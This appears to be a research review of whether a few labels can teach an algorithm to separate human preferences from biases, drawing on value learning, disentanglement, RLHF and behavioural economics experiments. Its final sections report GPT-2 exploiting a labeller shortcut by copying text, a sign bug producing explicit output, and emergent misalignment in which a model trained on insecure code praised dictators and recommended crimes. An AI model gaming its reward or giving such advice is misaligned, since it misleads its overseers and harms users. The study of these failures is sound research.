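The last learner predicted moves best but learned almost nothing about what people wanted. As Armstrong argues, better prediction does not bring better knowledge of preferences. But the table also gives some reason for optimism. Starting from a rational planner raised the score from about 3 to 86 per cent, and one of the sample entries in Armstrong's labelled set is that people are at least weakly rational. That single assumption worked well here because most of the simulated people were close to rational.

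Shah and colleagues nevertheless thought that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from planning with a neural network, which is only approximate. In their tests, an exact planner that assumed rationality earned 98.1 per cent of the reward for the rational person, compared with 86.9 per cent for the learner given known rewards. It also beat both learners for all five biased people without noise, even though none of them was rational. For two of the noisy people, however, it earned less than 9 per cent.

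The biases may have done little harm because the task was so simple. Someone who eventually reaches the best square and stays there has shown which square they want, even if they took an odd route. The experiment also provides little evidence about small labelled sets, since it used a large set of 7,000 grids with known rewards and Shah and colleagues did not vary the number. It used a single planner for every grid, so it did not test Armstrong's main worry, that biases differ in kind. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

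A bias can sometimes make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole who could risk falling in to reach one of two rewards. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are, so she reveals nothing about which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner can infer what she wants from this only if it knows she is an optimist, since otherwise it might conclude that she doesn't mind falling into holes.

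*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) has a related result about people who make yes-or-no decisions with incomplete information. Their preferences, which consist of a trade-off between two kinds of mistake, are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. For instance, a doctor who sees only obvious cases reveals little about whether she would rather treat a healthy patient or miss a sick one. The paper extends the result to people who decide suboptimally.

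### Hidden factors in pictures

The closest formal parallel to Armstrong's problem comes from research on images. A program draws pictures of objects from settings for shape, size, colour and other factors. The aim is for an algorithm, given only the pictures, to describe each one with a list of numbers, each tracking one factor. Researchers call such a description *disentangled*.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the algorithm and the data. If the program chooses size *s* and brightness *b* independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, then (*s* + *b*)/√2 and (*s* − *b*)/√2 are also independent and follow that same curve. An algorithm could describe every picture perfectly with these two numbers, but each of them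 mixes size with brightness. They showed that whenever there are two or more independent factors, infinitely many descriptions mix every factor with every other and still produce exactly the same pictures.

The theorem on human policies shows that the right decomposition has alternatives. This theorem shows that some of the alternatives are thoroughly entangled, which is closer to what Armstrong fears from principal component analysis. It does not show that an algorithm will choose one of them, because real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. To see what happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but there seemed to be no way to tell which ones without labels.

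In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained another 52,000 models on four of these data sets, this time labelling either 100 or 1,000 pictures with the true values of the hidden factors. The impossibility theorem no longer applied, because the labels gave the algorithm some information about those factors.

A hundred labels were enough to pick out good models among those trained without labels. Using the labels during training as well gave better results in 70.5 per cent of trials. Networks trained only on the labelled pictures did worse than those that also used the unlabelled ones. These results resemble the optimistic scenario.

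Locatello and colleagues also tested imperfect labels. They tried rounding each factor to at most five values, replacing a tenth of the values with random ones, and labelling only two of the factors. None of these changes made the results much worse. But with 100 labels that covered only two factors, using the labels in training was no better than using them to choose between finished models.

### Why people may be harder than pictures

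The program chose each factor independently, so a big object was no more likely to be red than a small one. But people's preferences, beliefs and biases influence one another. For example, a man who wants to keep smoking may find it easier to believe that smoking is safe. An algorithm that looked for independent factors might then combine his wish and his belief into one factor.

Each label also contained much more information than a verdict about a person would. The 100 labelled pictures were about 0.01 per cent of the largest set, so that set had roughly a million pictures. Each label gave all the factors of one picture, which singled it out from the rest and so supplied about 20 bits. The 100 labels supplied about 2,000 bits in total, while 100 labelled acts would supply at most 1.6 bits each, or 160 in total.

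The errors that Locatello and colleagues added were random, so they tended to cancel out. But people who label human behaviour may share a mistake. If most of them think that anyone who eats cake at midnight is being weak-willed, more labels will only repeat that mistake.

The researchers also had a complete list of the factors, and chose from it even when they labelled only two. Nobody has such a list for people, and what we call "bias" is probably many factors. Finally, Locatello and colleagues tested each model on 10,000 further pictures produced in the same way as the labelled ones. This shows how well a few labels work for familiar kinds of example, but in the pessimistic scenario the failures occur on unfamiliar ones.

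### Labels that fit two concepts

An algorithm can misclassify unfamiliar examples when the labels it learned from fit more than one concept. Suppose that every smiling face in a labelled set has a red bar across the picture and every frowning face has a blue one. An algorithm could learn to recognise either smiles or red bars, and a million more pictures of the same kind would not show which was meant, but one labelled picture of a frowning face with a red bar would. Labels for biases could have the same problem. If every labelled bias is also something that people regret, the algorithm can't tell whether "bias" means a departure from rationality or a cause of regret.

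*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses a similar set-up with about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. A classifier labels each person as smiling or not smiling, but each picture also has a watermark whose strength is related to the correct label. The pictures fall into four groups, depending on whether the person is smiling and whether the watermark is strong or faint. Scoring each group separately would show whether the classifier relied on the face or the watermark.

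A high score on ordinary pictures would not show that the labels had identified the intended concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a neural network's internal activity often score highly while relying heavily on features that go with the concept but aren't necessary for it. This is a problem for the hope in *Alignment By Default* that labels only have to identify a concept the network already has, because they may identify a neighbouring concept instead.

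One response is to learn several concepts that fit the labels and then ask people to choose. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee and colleagues train a set of classifiers that all fit the labelled examples but disagree about new ones, then use a few labels on the new examples to pick one. They tested this method on faces in which two attributes always occurred together, and it did better than earlier methods in all but one setting. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposes a similar method. It argues that a single classifier that fits the labels may be far from the right one on new data, and that a set spread as widely as possible is more likely to include one close to it.

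They also give a formula for how many randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of *N* classifiers with probability at least 1 − δ:

*m* = 2(ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference between the error rates of the best classifier and the second best. Suppose that half of the new faces have the "wrong" bar. A perfect smile detector then makes no errors and a bar detector is wrong half the time, so Δ is 0.5, and about 35 labels are enough to choose between them with 95 per cent confidence. Choosing among a million classifiers with the same gap would take only about 140 labels. But if there are just two classifiers and their error rates are 5 points apart, it takes about 3,500.

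Having many possible concepts is not much of a problem if one is clearly better than the rest. In the pessimistic scenario, though, all the classifiers might mix preferences with biases and make errors at similar rates. Choosing between them would take many labels, and the best one might still be poor.

Armstrong and Gorman have worked on this problem under the name *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where its usual signs no longer occur together. *CoinRun* (2023) applies their algorithm, ACE, to a video game. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so the training data fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of going right. The paper describes success in this one test environment as a good start and expresses hope that ACE could scale to a full solution. In a 2025 paper on ACE, the candidate concepts have to disagree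 *selectively*, on only some of the new examples. This is sensible because many new faces may still have the usual bar, and a smile detector and a bar detector should agree about those.

These methods make each label more informative by directing people to the cases that matter. If an algorithm can't determine whether "bias" means regret, it could request a label for a mistake that somebody is glad to have made. But the smiling faces contain only one ambiguity, and one well-chosen label resolves it. If each area of human life brings a new ambiguity, the algorithm will need at least one label in each area, much as Armstrong expects.

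### Comparing actions with approval

Another way to get by with fewer labels is to compare actions with approval, as Sammy Martin suggested in the comments on Armstrong's post.

Suppose that we measure how much more Nora values cake than salad. Her choices at dinner suggest 2 units more, while her approval suggests 1 unit less. If *v* is her true preference, *a* the bias in her actions and *b* the bias in her approval, then

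*v* + *a* = 2 and *v* + *b* = −1, so *a* − *b* = 3.

Her preference cancels out, so we learn something about her biases without knowing what she wants. But we can't yet tell which process is biased. If her approval is unbiased, she wants salad and gives in to temptation. If her actions are unbiased, she wants cake and approves of salad because it sounds better. A third source, such as her facial expression while eating, would add a third equation but also a third unknown bias. The comparison would also miss any bias that affected both processes equally, because that bias would cancel out along with her preference.

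The method therefore needs a further assumption about which source to trust. Martin thought that approval was typically less biased than action, "or at least differently" biased. He also assumed that preferences and beliefs vary less than biases do between acting and approving. This seems reasonable for racial bias, which he expected to differ between the two. It seems less reasonable for Nora if she is hungry at dinner and not at breakfast, since her preferences themselves may have changed.

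Martin knew of research that combined several sources to learn preferences more accurately, but none that used the differences between actions and approval in this way. As a first test, he suggested training one algorithm on people's behaviour and another on their judgments, then checking whether they learned different policies. A simulation could show which policy was right only after a programmer had decided how actions and approval differ, which is the assumption in question.

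### Training people to fit the model

An algorithm that learns from approval also needs a model of how people decide what to approve. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviours and an algorithm infers a reward function from their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's answers fit the algorithm's model of how they choose, without changing what they wanted.

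Their participants watched short clips of a delivery vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. In one clip, the vehicle might collect two coins while driving away from its destination, and in another it might drive straight towards its destination without arriving. People prefer the first clip under the *partial return* model, because it earned more points, but the second under the *regret* model, because the vehicle's decisions were closer to the best available. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model will misinterpret people's answers.

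Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first showed people either the points (partial return) or the regret for each clip. This made people's answers fit the corresponding model better than a control group's, but the method only works if somebody already knows the reward function. They next trained people to calculate one of the two quantities themselves, with ten people in each group, which also improved the fit. Training people to use regret led to better reward functions too, but training them to use partial return led to comparatively poor ones, so a better fit did not guarantee that the algorithm would learn a good reward function.

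The training carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship. People who had learned to add up points still did so, but the answers of those who had learned to calculate regret fitted the regret model no better than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that calculating regret and learning a new game had tired these people. The control group's answers also already fitted the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement. Changing only the wording of the question helped too, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

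The experimenters had taught everyone the same rewards, so differences between the groups' answers probably came from how people made the comparison. This partly supports Martin's assumption, because it suggests that people's judgments can change while their preferences stay the same. But a person who counts the coins and a person who judges the driving are answering different questions, and neither is necessarily mistaken. An algorithm that treated every difference between actions and approval as a bias would get this wrong.

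## Experiments on people: taste, belief or error

Experts on human choice have read the papers that Armstrong hopes an algorithm will learn from, and they can run new experiments when the papers don't answer a question. If they still disagree about which choices are mistakes, a few labels from people like them may be a poor guide for the algorithm.

### An employer with two cut-offs

Economists usually give one of two explanations when an employer treats equally qualified applicants differently. In *taste-based* discrimination, she dislikes one group. In *statistical* discrimination, she has no such dislike but correctly believes that the group is less productive on average, and she uses that belief to judge applicants whose ability she can't observe. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) adds the possibility that her belief about the group is false.

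In their model, an employer sees each applicant's test score, which is a noisy measure of productivity. With the numbers from one of their examples, she estimates productivity as

estimate = 0.8 × test score + 0.2 × what she believes the group's average to be.

She hires anyone whose estimate is high enough. For group M she requires an estimate of 6 and believes the average is 5, so an applicant from M needs a test score of 6.25. Suppose we see her hire applicants from group F only if they score at least 6.75. Each row below explains this equally well.

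| Explanation | Average she believes F has | F's true average | Estimate she requires from F | Test score F needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 5 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |
| Accurate belief | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| False belief | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 6.75 |

Sending her identical applications from both groups would reveal the discrimination but not the reason for it. Researchers therefore often measure how productive the groups really are. Suppose they find that F's true average is 4.5 and assume that she knows this. They will calculate that she requires an estimate of 6.3 from F and attribute the extra 0.3 to dislike. But if she believes the average is 3, she has no dislike, and if she believes it is 5, they have underestimated her dislike. Measuring productivity can at most show that she isn't both unprejudiced and correctly informed.

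Asking her what she believes would supply the missing information, because her belief and her cut-off together determine the estimate she requires. Another method is to show her more test scores. She then relies less on the group average, so the effect of her belief fades while the effect of any dislike remains. With four scores for each applicant, an employer who believes that F's average is 3 but has no dislike would now require a mean score of about 6.19 from F and 6.06 from M. One who dislikes F would still require about 6.49 from F.

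Like experiments on Nora, both methods work only if we already know how the employer combines evidence and decides. If the employer ignored the extra scores of applicants from F, her cut-off would stay at 6.75 and she would appear to dislike those applicants.

### What the employers believed

Bohren and colleagues tested this with 589 people from the United States and India, who acted as workers and answered 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers, which gave age, gender, country and details such as a favourite film, and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. A hire earned the employer one cent per correct answer, minus the wage, so we can compare gaps in pay directly with gaps in performance. The employers also estimated each group's average score.

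| Comparison | Gap in offers (cents) | Gap in correct answers | Gap that employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Indians minus Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Aged 33 or under minus older | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

Employers expected Indians to do much better than Americans and offered them more, but the premium was 0.58 cents smaller than this expectation justified. Any remaining prejudice was therefore against Indians. Someone who saw only the offers and scores would conclude that employers were prejudiced against Americans, who scored slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be chance. For gender, the offers and scores alone suggest a prejudice against men worth 2.27 cents, which falls to 0.84 cents once we account for employers' beliefs. Even this remainder need not be dislike, since some employers may have wanted to pay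 men and women similarly out of fairness.

This analysis depends on employers reporting their beliefs honestly. Bohren and colleagues offered half of the employers a large reward for accuracy, and that half gave nearly the same answers as the rest. But people can sincerely hold a belief because they dislike a group. To test for this, the researchers told the employers the true averages and asked for ten more offers. They reasoned that employers would adjust their offers if they had merely been misinformed, but probably not if their beliefs came from dislike.

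The premium for Indians halved in the simplest comparison, and fell by about four-fifths in an analysis that allowed for differences between employers. The gap between men and women widened, because employers had underestimated the real difference in scores. These changes suggest that false beliefs explained much of the original pattern. However, the researchers did not measure beliefs again, and some employers may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted.

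A maths test has an answer key, which made it easier to measure performance fairly. Outside the laboratory, discrimination can distort the measure of performance itself. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that baseball pitchers from minorities expect umpires to be unfair and change how they pitch, which makes their records look worse.

They also reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tried to distinguish dislike from statistical discrimination, but only seven tested for false beliefs. This is a problem for Armstrong's suggestion that an algorithm could take a collection of research as roughly true. An algorithm that did this with these papers might learn to classify many false beliefs as preferences, and more papers of the same kind would not correct this error.

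### Boxes with and without risk

Attitudes to risk might likewise reflect what people want, or they might come from errors in working out what a gamble is worth. People often pay more than the average payout for a small chance of winning money, but less than the average payout for a large chance. With losses, the pattern reverses. People also tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, which economists call *loss aversion*.

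*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) removed the risk from standard gambles. In one task, 90 of 100 boxes contain $25 each and the other ten are empty. A *lottery* pays whatever is in one box chosen at random. Its *mirror* pays the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Someone who dislikes risk may reasonably value the lottery at less than $22.50, but valuing the mirror at any amount other than $22.50 is a mistake.

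The 184 people in his main experiment made this mistake, overvaluing mirrors with few full boxes and undervaluing mirrors with many. The fourfold pattern of gains and losses was about 97 per cent as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly for mirrors also tended to show them strongly for lotteries (correlation 0.62).

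Oprea concluded that the patterns mostly come from complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out a value. People seemed to be using rough shortcuts to avoid careful thought. He claimed only that the prices people put on lotteries are unlikely to reveal their preferences about risk reliably, not that nobody has such preferences. If he is right, a famous set of apparent preferences should be classed as biases. He argued that policy-makers should not treat the patterns as showing what is good for people.

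Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and concluded that the experiment had confused its participants. Three-quarters of them got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuation of a mirror matched its true value, while lotteries still showed the usual pattern. A post on the blog Data Colada reports that 21 per cent of his participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance. In earlier studies the figure was about 3 per cent.

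Careless answers can look like an attitude to risk. If someone picks valuations at random between $0 and $25, the average will be about $12.50, which is far too much for a 10 per cent chance of $25 and far too little for a 90 per cent chance. Someone can therefore reproduce the classic pattern without having any preference about risk or reading the question.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) showed that the result for the error-free group depends on using the median. In the same group, the mean valuation of mirrors still departed from their true value in the usual direction, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong as before. He also argued that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before continuing, and their error rate on the mirror questions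 more than halved as they went. In his view, the errors mostly reflected how little effort people made.

The choice between mean and median matters because many people valued the mirrors exactly right. If five people value a mirror at its true $22.50 and four value it at $15, the median shows no error, while the mean is more than $3 too low. Both are valid summaries, but the median describes the typical person and so leaves out the mistakes of a large minority.

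Oprea's reply makes it hard to attribute all the results to people confusing mirrors with lotteries, but it does not rule out careless answering. A careless person would misprice both, which would also produce a correlation between them. In a sense the two sides agree, since Oprea counts low effort as a response to complexity, but they disagree about whether the mistakes in his experiment explain people's choices in earlier, simpler experiments. The answer may differ between patterns. In Oprea's student sample, which had more training and higher stakes, the fourfold pattern was 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, but loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong.

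### Three ways to spot a mistake

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods economists use to identify poor choices. They call a choice *improvable* if someone with the same information and aims, but a perfect ability to work out the best option, would choose differently. The first method is to check whether the person misunderstood the problem, and the second is to ask how confident she is in her decision. The third, Oprea's, is to look for the same pattern of choices in a matched task where it must be a mistake.

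They applied the methods to two patterns in risky choice. One is a reluctance to take small gambles. The other, the *common ratio effect*, occurs when someone prefers a certain £30 to an 80 per cent chance of £45, but changes her mind when we divide both chances by four. She then prefers a 20 per cent chance of £45 to a 25 per cent chance of £30.

The methods gave conflicting results. Checking for misunderstandings gave no reason to think that either pattern was a mistake. Matching suggested that both were mistakes. The confidence ratings suggested the opposite, that people chose poorly when they did *not* show the patterns.

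In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues investigated why. People often reported low confidence because they might be unlucky or liked both options about equally, neither of which means they had chosen badly. The matching method had a different problem, since some people thought the risk-free tasks involved risk. Among those who understood the tasks, both patterns remained strong in the risky choices but became much weaker in the risk-free ones. This favours Oprea's critics, although he studied different patterns.

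Checking for misunderstandings was not enough either, because it missed a substantial share of the choices in the risk-free tasks that could certainly have been improved. A person can understand every option and still fail to work out which is best, and in a risky task the experimenters have no correct answer to compare the choice with.

### A random number and the price of chocolate

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, measured how much digits from people's social security numbers change what they offer for products. 55 business students considered their digits as a price and then made offers for six products, knowing that they might really have to buy. Students with digits in the lowest fifth offered $9.55 on average for a box of Belgian chocolates, compared with $20.64 for those in the highest fifth. For a cordless keyboard, the averages were about $16 and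 $56.

Nearly all the students, whatever their number, offered more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. They seemed to know which products they valued more, but not how much any product was worth in dollars. A student's offer of $20 therefore reflects both a preference and a bias, and labelling it as only one of them would lose information.

Later experiments found smaller effects on prices. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) found no effect on the price of a bottle of wine when sellers could see that the anchor was random. Anchoring is much more reliable for factual estimates. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated classic experiments with 36 samples of people and found even larger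 anchoring effects than the originals had for estimates such as the distance from San Francisco to New York.

Psychologists also disagree about whether anchoring is irrational. In *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) model a person who starts from an anchor and adjusts her estimate in steps. Each step takes time, and later steps improve the estimate less than early ones. Suppose she starts 32 units away from the best estimate and each step halves the distance. If each unit of error costs her a penny and each step takes time worth three pence, she should take three steps, which remove 16, 8 and 4 units. A fourth would remove only 2 units, so she should stop while her estimate is still 4 units too close to the anchor.

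Lieder and colleagues tested a prediction of this model in separate experiments that varied the penalties for time and error. People adjusted further from the anchor when the penalty for error was higher, and less far when the penalty for time was higher. The model explains why people stop adjusting early better than it explains why they would start from a number they know is random.

Under Armstrong's definition, the leftover 4 units are a bias even if stopping was sensible, because a person with unlimited thinking power would have continued. Bernheim and colleagues, who draw a similar distinction, would call the estimate improvable, but not a mistake if the effort saved was worth the lost accuracy. Someone labelling examples for an algorithm might reasonably mark the leftover error or leave it unmarked, depending on whether the instructions referred to "biases" or "mistakes".

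### Defending a choice one did not make

So far, the difficulty has been discovering preferences that people already have, but some preferences may form only when people choose, or even afterwards. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. In a few trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. Many explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

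The researchers call this *choice blindness*. It shows that a fluent explanation of a choice can be wrong, but not that people had no preference beforehand. Someone may slightly prefer one face, care little about the task and fail to notice the swap. Johansson and colleagues (2014) found stronger evidence in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, where they asked people to choose between the same faces again. After a swap they had not noticed, people became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, seemingly because believing they had chosen it changed what they liked.

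This complicates asking people to label their own choices. If a man is wrongly told that he chose a photograph and then says that he likes it, his answer may accurately describe what he likes now but not what he liked when he chose. His full policy includes what he would have said with and without the swap, but we could know both answers and still not know which preference a machine should serve. That question hardly matters for photographs of strangers, and the experiment does not show that his stronger preferences, such as not wanting to be in pain, would be as easy to change.

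### Disgust and moral judgment

Armstrong's evidence for entanglement includes the claim that the moral preference for purity reuses some of the machinery of disgust. Researchers often test this connection by disgusting people with something irrelevant and seeing whether they judge others more harshly. Early experimenters reported that they did. In one experiment, people who drank something bitter judged the behaviour in short stories to be more wrong than people who drank water or something sweet did.

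The effect has not held up well. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined published and unpublished studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* and found an average effect of about 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the bitter-drink experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people, compared with 57 in the original, and did not find the effect. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) also failed to confirm, in much larger samples, a related finding that feeling clean makes people judge wrongdoing more leniently.

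These failures count against the idea that disgust easily spills over into moral judgment. The two could still use the same parts of the brain, if the brain keeps track of what caused the disgust. Chapman and colleagues (2009) found some evidence of this overlap. The muscle that raises the upper lip responded to unpleasant tastes, disgusting photographs and unfair offers in a game about dividing money. However, the game tested unfairness rather than impurity, and a shared facial expression is weak evidence for shared processing deeper in the brain.

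### Separating signals that overlap

Even if purity and disgust do share machinery, it may be possible to tell them apart. Suppose that two brain signals, *x* and *y*, both respond to physical disgust *d* and to moral disapproval *m*:

*x* = 3*d* + *m* and *y* = *d* + 3*m*.

Each signal depends on both disgust and disapproval, but we can calculate the two values from the signals together, using *d* = (3*x* − *y*)/8 and *m* = (3*y* − *x*)/8. If we didn't know the weights, we could work them out from two suitable recordings in which we knew the true values of *d* and *m*. Looking for the main directions in unlabelled recordings might well produce mixtures of disgust and disapproval, as Armstrong fears, but a couple of good labels would be enough to separate the two.

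Neuroscientists have separated real signals in this way. Scans had shown that physical pain and the pain of rejection activate some of the same brain regions. *Separate Neural Representations for Physical Pain and Social Rejection* (Woo and colleagues, 2014) compared detailed patterns of brain activity when people felt heat on their arm and when they looked at a photograph of a former partner who had rejected them. The patterns differed even within the shared regions, and a computer could learn to distinguish them.

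Separation fails when the signals carry too little information. If the brain had only one signal, *x* = *d* + *m*, a reading of 4 could come from any *d* and *m* that add up to 4, and more recordings would not help. The weights might also change between situations, so labels from one would be misleading in another. Shared machinery makes the pessimistic scenario possible, but the scenario also requires the mixing to be irreversible or too irregular to learn from a few examples.

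Woo and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing when each participant was feeling heat and when she was looking at the photograph. To train a similar program to distinguish preferences from biases, researchers would first have to agree on which choices reflected a preference and which reflected a bias.

### How far to trust an expert's label

Some choices are easy to label. Someone who values a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance has almost certainly made a mistake, and we need to assume only that she prefers more money to less. The same goes for someone who understands that a mirror pays a certain $22.50 and offers $15 for it. Experts could build a small and reliable labelled set from such cases. But these cases are easy to label because we already know what the person wants, so they offer little practice with cases in which we don't.

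In harder cases, experts may share the same mistake. If ten economists in the tradition that Bohren and colleagues reviewed had seen only the test scores and the lower offers to Americans, most might have labelled the offers as prejudice. Their labels would have agreed but been largely wrong, so measuring agreement between labellers would not have detected the mistake. Knowing what the employers believed would have helped more than another hundred labels.

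Labels would therefore be more useful if they recorded the evidence behind them. The label "The employer offered less because she expected fewer correct answers, and offered more after seeing the real scores" gives an algorithm something to look for in other cases, unlike the single word "belief". Each of these longer labels requires an experiment or an interview, which is a reason to collect few of them and choose them carefully.

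Labels for preferences are also harder to justify than labels for mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues argue that evidence of a misunderstanding is a reason to disregard a choice, but finding no misunderstanding does not show that the choice reflects what the person wants. They doubt that any evidence could prove someone's standards wrong if she understood her options perfectly and chose the best one by those standards. An expert can often say with confidence that a buyer misread the price. If the buyer read it correctly and still paid too much for a box of chocolates, the expert can say only that he has found no mistake.

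## Language models trained on a few examples

If experts can confidently label only the easy cases, a small labelled set will be most useful to an algorithm that has already learned the category from other data and only needs to identify which category the labels refer to. Researchers can test this with language models. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples. If fine-tuning on a few examples changes how the model behaves on many subjects, the model probably learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

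### Style from 5,000 choices

In an early test, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's language model GPT-2 continue passages from books, then paid labellers to pick the most positive of four continuations. They used RLHF to reward GPT-2 for text that fitted these choices and penalise it for straying too far from its original way of writing. After 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time. Using 20,000 choices made almost no difference.

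Each label was a choice among four options and carried at most two bits, so the 5,000 labels carried at most 10,000 bits. That is far too little to teach a model what cheerful English looks like, so GPT-2 must have learned most of this in pretraining.

The model did less well at summarising. After 60,000 choices, it mostly copied whole sentences, and only 2.5 per cent of the sentences in its news summaries were new. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) offers two explanations. The first is that the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. The second is that labellers could work very quickly by choosing whatever copied, a shortcut OpenAI thought the model was probably exploiting. Labellers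 even preferred an article's first three sentences to summaries written by people, which the researchers considered accurate and better at capturing the main point.

A programming error once reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Because the penalty was also reversed, the text stayed fluent, and the model learned to produce the sexually explicit passages that labellers were told to rate lowest. As with Nora's negated decomposition, the same learned category could be used for opposite aims.

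### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a much larger model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, 43 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. The training examples averaged about 750 tokens each, so they contained far more information than 1,000 one-word verdicts would.

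Thirteen of the examples showed the model how to turn down harmful requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. The sample is small, but the result fits Armstrong's prediction that a category learned from a few labels will fail where the usual signs are missing.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues studied what fine-tuning changes in a language model. At each point in a fine-tuned model's answers, they checked which token the original model would have chosen next. The two models agreed on 77.7 per cent of tokens, and the differences were mostly in style, such as "Thank", "However" and apologies. They then put a general instruction and three example answers in the prompts of original models, instead of fine-tuning them. These models matched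 or beat some fine-tuned ones.

However, counting tokens can hide an important change. Two 100-word accounts of the widow who sets a place for her dead husband might share nearly all their tokens but contain opposite verdicts on whether this is a mistake.

### How much fine-tuning adds

Later tests suggest that the hypothesis holds better for the style of a model's answers than for their substance. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-trained model got many maths questions wrong, but an automated judge still preferred its answers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial changes were enough to make a model safer and less toxic, but not enough for it to match a fully fine-tuned model on maths or on questions about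 common misconceptions.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis more precise by measuring how much information a model needs to do a task well. They define this as the length of the shortest program that, using the model, reaches a chosen score:

*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = min {length of *P* : score of *P* on *T* using θ ≥ δ}.

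Here *T* is the task, δ the score, θ the pretrained model and *P* the program, which may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model. None of the three models solved more than 30 per cent of a set of school maths problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent, but the smallest model needed a program of about six gigabytes to reach its best score. A very short program can therefore bring out much, but not all, of a model's ability.

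This supports the optimistic idea that labels might only need to show the algorithm where to look in what it has read. However, the measured length doesn't include the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many programs and kept the ones that did best on problems with known answers. An equally short program for separating preferences from biases might exist, but finding it this way would require knowing the correct answers, which nobody does.

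### From insecure code to crime

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can have broad effects. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and gave no warning. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. Researchers call this broad change *emergent misalignment*.

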